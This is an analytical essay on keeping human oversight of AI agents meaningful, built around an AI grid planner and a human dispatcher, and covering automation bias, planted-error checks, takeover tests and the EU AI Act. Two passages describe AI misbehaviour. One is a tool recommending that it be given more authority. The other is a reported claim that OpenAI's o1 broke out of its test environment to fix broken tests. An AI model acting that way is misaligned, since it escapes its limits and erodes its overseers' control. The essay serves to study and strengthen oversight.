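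Suppose Loom shows twelve paragraph-long continuations at a time. Picking one supplies log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of information, while specifying the wording of a paragraph might take several hundred bits, so the model determines nearly all of the text. But twenty choices in a row select one path out of 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹. A person can therefore steer the text while determining very little of its wording, provided that the continuations differ in ways that matter and the person can tell which are good.

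In the discussion of the proposal, one sympathetic critic said that "the human is doing the steering" captures an important truth but is false unless qualified. The critic argued that the model also steers, since it determines which continuations appear, and that its influence may grow as models improve. Another objected that nobody knows how to say whether a person retains control over the cyborg they become part of. A supporter agreed that this mattered and said the work aimed to find systems in which the person does stay in control. A participant also suggested that the human and model together might develop goals that neither had alone.

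These replies are candid, but they leave the proposal's central claim untested. Researchers could test it using the goal-based definition of control. They could give the person a goal that the model's text tends to drift away from, change the goal halfway through, and see whether the person reaches both. This would reveal whether the person was just following the model's lead, but not whether the model had gradually changed the person's own goals.

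"Cyborgism" concedes that it is hard to make AI more useful without making it more like an agent. For example, an engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape or its aim, but only up to a point, because the wind is unpredictable. To do better, the engineer has to install a computer that corrects the missile's course in flight. The choices a person makes in Loom are also ideal training data for a model that would make those choices itself. Much of the evidence for cyborgism was anecdotal, and the proposal's most experienced user reported that GPT-3 had helped alignment research mainly in indirect ways.

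### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern argues that tools are unstable for two reasons: agents are worth more to their owners, and they also end up more intelligent.

The first reason is partly speed. By Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, if a person accounts for a fraction h of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. In Gwern's example, human review takes up half of a trading program's running time, so speeding up the rest can at most double the program's speed. Suppose a planner needs one minute to produce a plan and the dispatcher needs four to approve it. Making the planner ten times faster cuts the total from 5 minutes to 4.1, and removing the dispatcher as well cuts it to six seconds. As the planner gets faster, the dispatcher accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay.

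Whether anyone will pay to avoid the delay depends on the work. Microseconds are worth money in trading, but a dispatcher with twenty minutes before a line overloads gains little from saving four of them. Gwern also mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, where people struggled to identify a fault and intervene before the losses mounted. That example supports the claim about pressure but also shows why a company might regret giving in to it.

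The second reason is that an agent can choose what to learn from. For instance, a fixed experiment to find the least reliable of ten relays would test all ten equally often, whereas an adaptive one would soon concentrate on the doubtful ones. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that, with enough data, the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent that only communicates is a tool.

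This argument is persuasive about learning, but it doesn't show that the finished system needs to act without approval. AlphaGo improved by making moves in simulated games. A planner could similarly operate a simulated grid through a million storms, then advise a dispatcher who gives every order. Critics of the essay have similarly argued that a system that chooses its own training examples is still far from fully autonomous. The proof also assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and on a real grid it might learn this by causing a blackout. However, an advisory planner can't experiment on the real grid to discover what the simulator leaves out.

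A tool might also recommend that it be given more authority. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the plan that makes the best use of its controller's resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. A planner asked for the fastest way to restore power might recommend that the company stop requiring the dispatcher's approval, and that might indeed be faster. The company can bar the planner from proposing changes to its own authority and consider such changes separately, when no storm is under way.

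*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about AI risk, argues that engineers can't make AI a docile tool just by wishing for one. According to the page, laboratories build agents because users want them, and training models to be effective tends to make them more driven anyway. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. If this is right, designers who want a system to remain advisory have to limit what it can access and can't rely only on its intended use.

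### What could resist the pressure

**Liability.** Suppose a review costs the grid company $5, the dispatcher catches 80% of bad plans, and each bad plan that gets through costs the company $1 million in damages. The review saves the company money as long as more than one plan in 160,000 is bad. If the law made the company pay for all the harm to the public, and that harm came to $10 million per bad plan, the threshold would fall to one in 1.6 million. Liability can therefore delay the dispatcher's removal for a long time, but the review would still stop being worth its cost if the planner became good enough. The calculation also assumes that the dispatcher checks the plans, since the company gains no protection from errors by paying for a signature without a check.

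A law can require a human decision regardless of the drawbacks. Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. That pressure should be weaker for a grid company than for a trading firm, because the grid company usually has no competitor operating the same lines. The pressure is stronger in the military. Gwern describes signs that operational demands on the American drone programme were slowly turning its human overseers into rubber stamps, despite official promises to keep a person involved in decisions.

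Autor, an economist, and Manyika, a Google executive, argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) that expertise is most valuable in high-stakes, one-off decisions with no clear right answer. They warn that a machine that almost automates a job makes a bad collaborator. Their main example is CheXpert, an AI tool that read scans better than two thirds of radiologists in one experiment. Radiologists who used it did no better on average, because they often overrode its predictions when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain and their own judgement was better. The tool also lacked the medical histories that radiologists use, and they had no way to discuss a disagreement with it.

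They predicted in August 2025 that AI probably wouldn't be ready to replace such experts for most of the next decade. Machine reasoning has improved a good deal since then, so an operator's role may not last if it depends on the machine's present weaknesses. If the operator is needed because the planner lacks information, such as what a repair crew reports by phone, the role lasts until someone gives the planner that information. A role based on the right to decide whether the hospital or the water works loses power doesn't depend on the planner's weaknesses.

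Eric Drexler, who has written on AI as a collection of services, disagreed with Gwern in 2019, arguing that specialised tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency. The spread of coding agents has so far supported Gwern's view. But Gwern's argument predicts only a pressure towards agents, which varies with how much speed is worth, who bears the consequences of mistakes and whether rivals can do without the operator.

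An essay in an online forum argues that tightly coupled hybrids of people and AI are the only stable arrangement in which people keep a meaningful role. It compares them to cells and their mitochondria, which were once free-living bacteria and now can't survive alone. The essay argues against four alternatives. If AI is an adversary, the conflict ends when one side wins. If it is a slave or an isolated adviser, the arrangement erodes because anyone who gives the AI more freedom gains an advantage. If it rules as a god, the arrangement may last, but people are no longer needed. The essay therefore recommends building in mutual dependence, for example by requiring several independently supervised systems to approve any use of critical infrastructure.

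The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because mitochondria don't steer the cell. An operator could also be indispensable without being in control. The dependence may not be mutual either. If people contribute nothing that the machine needs, their approval is an imposed rule, subject to the same pressure as the slave's chains and the adviser's isolation. The recommendation to spread authority over several systems is sensible with or without the biological comparison.

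### Redesigning the operator's job

Restricting the machine doesn't guarantee that the operator will judge it well, so designers also need to consider the operator's job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing current AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Users have to pursue their own task while they grant permissions, follow a long plan and foresee its side effects. Developers often treat the users' approvals as evidence of success. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce more such plans, which makes careful review even less likely.

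This loop is plausible, and it fits the finding that people rate agreeable answers highly, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential mechanism and don't measure it. Their proposed remedies fall into six groups: strategic friction, decision design, monitoring of the overseer's behaviour, training, workload, and the design of the role. Many of these come from earlier research, but the paper doesn't report how large an effect each remedy has or what its drawbacks are. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations wouldn't be enough, because users rarely engage with every detail, and that a better interface alone can't fully fix the fatigue of long sessions or a mismatch between the user's abilities and how the system operates.

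Designers can choose among the remedies by finding out which condition of effective oversight is missing. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, use four conditions that Sterz and colleagues proposed: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise a problem), self-control (control of one's own conduct, which fatigue can undermine), and fitting intentions (the motivation to do the job properly). A dispatcher who can veto a plan but sees only a list of breaker numbers has causal power but little epistemic access. A dispatcher whose bonus depends on approving plans quickly may meet every condition except fitting intentions.

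In four workshops, Faas and colleagues asked people with expertise in psychology or computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points the AI had awarded wrongly, using what they knew of its weaknesses, or to settle borderline cases. They wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI decided, a meaningful contribution, and contact with other overseers. The workshops were small and didn't compare finished interfaces, so they are better evidence of what overseers want than of what makes overseers accurate.

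### Judging before seeing the advice

Seeing the planner's recommendation first can bias the dispatcher's judgement towards it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that users sometimes record their own decision before the AI's answer appears. The fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind gives some support to withholding the machine's verdict, since people who saw the AI's explanation and verdict relied on the AI too much. But the experiment didn't test whether writing down one's own answer first adds any benefit.

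Recording a judgement first also gives the dispatcher regular practice and creates a record of what the dispatcher would have concluded alone, which control-room logs usually lack. The company could then tell a dispatcher who agrees with the planner from one who merely follows it.

The main drawback is the time this takes. If an independent judgement takes ten minutes, requiring one for every plan would use up half the time before the line overloads. Requiring one for only one routine plan in twenty would add an average of half a minute per plan. The Tel Aviv students who worked with a much better classifier also gave their own judgement too much weight, and people may be even less willing to abandon an answer they have written down. The method is therefore best for decisions in which dispatchers have information of their own.

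Recording a judgement first is one example of a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that makes people think analytically at the moment of decision. Others include hiding the AI's answer until the user asks for it, and asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" before a consequential action. These features address uncritical acceptance of the AI's output, including fluent explanations. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A company that relies on user ratings to sell software therefore has a reason to leave such features out. Operators would probably click through a question that appeared with every plan without thinking about it, so it makes sense to reserve such questions for the few decisions that justify the delay.

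### Choosing which decisions need the operator

When a system makes more recommendations than anyone can review, the company has to decide which ones the operator sees. Showing only the uncertain ones can be a mistake, because a small chance of a disaster may matter more than a large chance of a nuisance.

| Plan | Chance that it is bad | Customer-hours lost if bad | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
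| Reroute power between two lines | 5% | 20 | 1 |
| Drain the reserve battery | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Cut off a district with a hospital | 0.2% | 20,000 | 40 |

In this example, ranking plans by uncertainty puts the rerouting first, but ranking them by expected loss puts it last. (Customer-hours are as crude a measure of harm as the customer-minutes on the earlier display, so the company would also have to give the hospital extra weight.)

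Escalation of this kind saves the operator's attention for the decisions that need it. It misses bad plans that the planner rates with high confidence, so the company should also have dispatchers review a random sample of plans that look safe. Dispatchers who see only difficult cases also lose touch with ordinary ones, as in Bainbridge's account of automation, and the random sample helps with this by showing them normal plans.

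Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which an agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes at once. This could help a dispatcher see that three harmless-looking steps together empty the battery. But it works only if nothing irreversible happens before the review.

### Reversible actions and delays

Some errors are harmless if the operator notices them in time. The planner could carry out the steps that are easy to undo and wait for approval before the first one that isn't. This would give the dispatcher time to study the plan while the planner relieves the most urgent overload, and would make it easier to recover from an error.

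*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human decisions to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. It also says that developers can relax approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. This is better than granting autonomy by default, but demonstrating reliability takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in 1,000 is bad, a company needs about 3,000 plans in a row without a bad one. At twenty plans a shift, this takes 150 shifts, and the company may have installed a new model by then. Approvals by dispatchers who no longer read the plans are not evidence that the planner is reliable.

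Delays can also cause harm. Waiting an hour before postponing maintenance on forty substations does no damage, but waiting ten minutes to relieve a line may cause the failure that the delay was meant to prevent. Whether an action is reversible also depends on timing. Draining a battery is reversible if there is time to recharge it, but not if a second line fails within the hour.

### Planted errors

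Results can be good even when dispatchers check plans poorly, so a company can test whether they still check by occasionally inserting a bad plan and automatically blocking it if a dispatcher approves it. Mitchell and colleagues call these known errors canaries, and suggest that a dispatcher who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

Planting errors can also restore the incentive to check. In the earlier example, a three-minute check that caught 80% of bad plans saved only 0.8 minutes on average once 0.5% of plans were bad, so the dispatcher sensibly stopped checking. Suppose the company now plants an error in one plan in forty and requires two hours of extra training for each one the dispatcher misses. A check then saves another 0.8 × 120 / 40 = 2.4 minutes on average, for a total of 3.2, which is slightly more than the time it takes. If the dispatcher resumes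 checking, the share of real bad plans that reach the grid falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, but checking takes three minutes per plan.

It takes many shifts to tell whether a particular dispatcher has lost the skill. Suppose a skilled dispatcher catches 80% of planted errors and one who has lost the skill catches 50%. If the company retrains anyone who catches twelve or fewer out of twenty, it will retrain about 87% of the dispatchers who have lost the skill and wrongly retrain about 3% of those who haven't. But if one plan in forty contains a planted error, a dispatcher has to review 800 plans, or 40 shifts' worth, to encounter twenty.

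Dispatchers who learn to recognise the planted errors may still miss real ones. They may also resent the tests or lose trust in a sound planner. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being useful once it becomes a target. If the company rewards long review times, for example, a dispatcher can leave the plan open while doing something else.

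### Manual practice and tested takeovers

Practicing without the machine helps operators keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task unaided, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Dispatchers can practice in a simulator, where mistakes don't cut off anyone's power. One practice shift in every twenty takes up 5% of their time, but the benefit is harder to calculate because it appears mostly in rare emergencies. This makes practice easy to cut when budgets are tight.

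Someone who can do a job may still be unable to take it over suddenly. On Air France Flight 447, the autopilot switched off when the speed sensors failed, and pilots with little recent experience of flying the aircraft by hand had to take over. They faced at least nineteen warnings and much inconsistent information, according to a description that Autor and Manyika quote. The pilots could have recovered by lowering the nose and keeping the wings level, an old technique, but they couldn't make sense of the situation.

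Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with a head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot already has both hands on the controls. They report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots use these displays than when aircraft land automatically. They give no figures, and pilots may choose different methods in different conditions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the display is safer. The planner could work in a similar way, showing how power would flow after each switch while the dispatcher builds the plan. The company would lose some speed, but the dispatcher would already be working on the plan if the planner failed.

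If a planner does most of the dispatcher's work, the company should test takeovers directly. It could disable the planner without warning during a simulated storm and time how long the dispatcher takes to make the lines safe. If a line would overload in twenty minutes and dispatchers typically need twenty-five, the company can't rely on them as a fallback, however experienced they are. It would then have to make the handover clearer, provide an automatic safe state or give the planner less to do. Planted errors can't replace this test, because a dispatcher may recognise a bad plan without knowing how to produce a better one.

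No single overseer can meet every need. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight checks individual outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and leads to redesign or retraining, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. A dispatcher who sees one night's plans couldn't know that the planner has cut off the same poor district in eleven of the last twelve storms, but someone with a year of records and no storm to manage could.

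### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a law from 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include some safety components used in supplying electricity, so the law might cover the dispatcher's planner, depending on its function. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As appropriate and proportionate, they must enable overseers to:

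- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

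The requirement on automation bias is sensible but modest, because being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. The airline pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert insisted afterwards that they would never respond that way. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do, but barely cover whether they realistically can at each decision. A grid company could provide a training course on automation bias, a clear manual and a stop button, then give each dispatcher 36 seconds per plan. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether this counts as effective oversight under Article 14. Results from takeover tests and planted errors would be better evidence for them than the existence of a stop button.

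### When the required human is a formality

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares vague claims of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. It draws on the scholar Ben Green, who argued that policies requiring human oversight rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In his view, such policies legitimise flawed algorithms and let government agencies avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause.

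The law can reward companies for involving a human in name only. Wilson and colleagues point out that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so adding a person may take those rights away. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. They argue that this exclusion gave companies an incentive to claim that a person was involved without explaining what the person did.

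The operator may also take the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. After a blackout, the company can produce a log showing that the dispatcher approved the plan that caused it, but not that forty other plans were waiting or that the manager complained whenever the dispatcher slowed down. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes responsibility as answerability. If answering for a decision means being able to give reasons for it, a dispatcher who never had time to read the plan can't answer for its contents, only for approving it.

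This criticism is convincing against a rule that requires only a person's presence, but it goes too far if it implies that human involvement never helps. Green found no empirical evidence that oversight policies improve decisions. In the 2024 meta-analysis, though, whether combining people with AI helped depended on whether the people or the AI did better alone. A blanket rule doesn't account for this difference. But abolishing the rule wouldn't make a flawed planner safer, and it would take away the dispatcher's best legal argument for more time, better information and the authority to refuse.

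A better rule would let a company claim human oversight only if it can show that its overseers catch errors, take over in time and refuse plans without being punished. The four conditions could then help to assign blame. It is fair to blame a rested, well-informed dispatcher who has enough time and still approves an obviously dangerous plan. But if the company allowed 36 seconds for a plan that takes three minutes to read, it should answer for the result, because it removed the dispatcher's access to the relevant facts.
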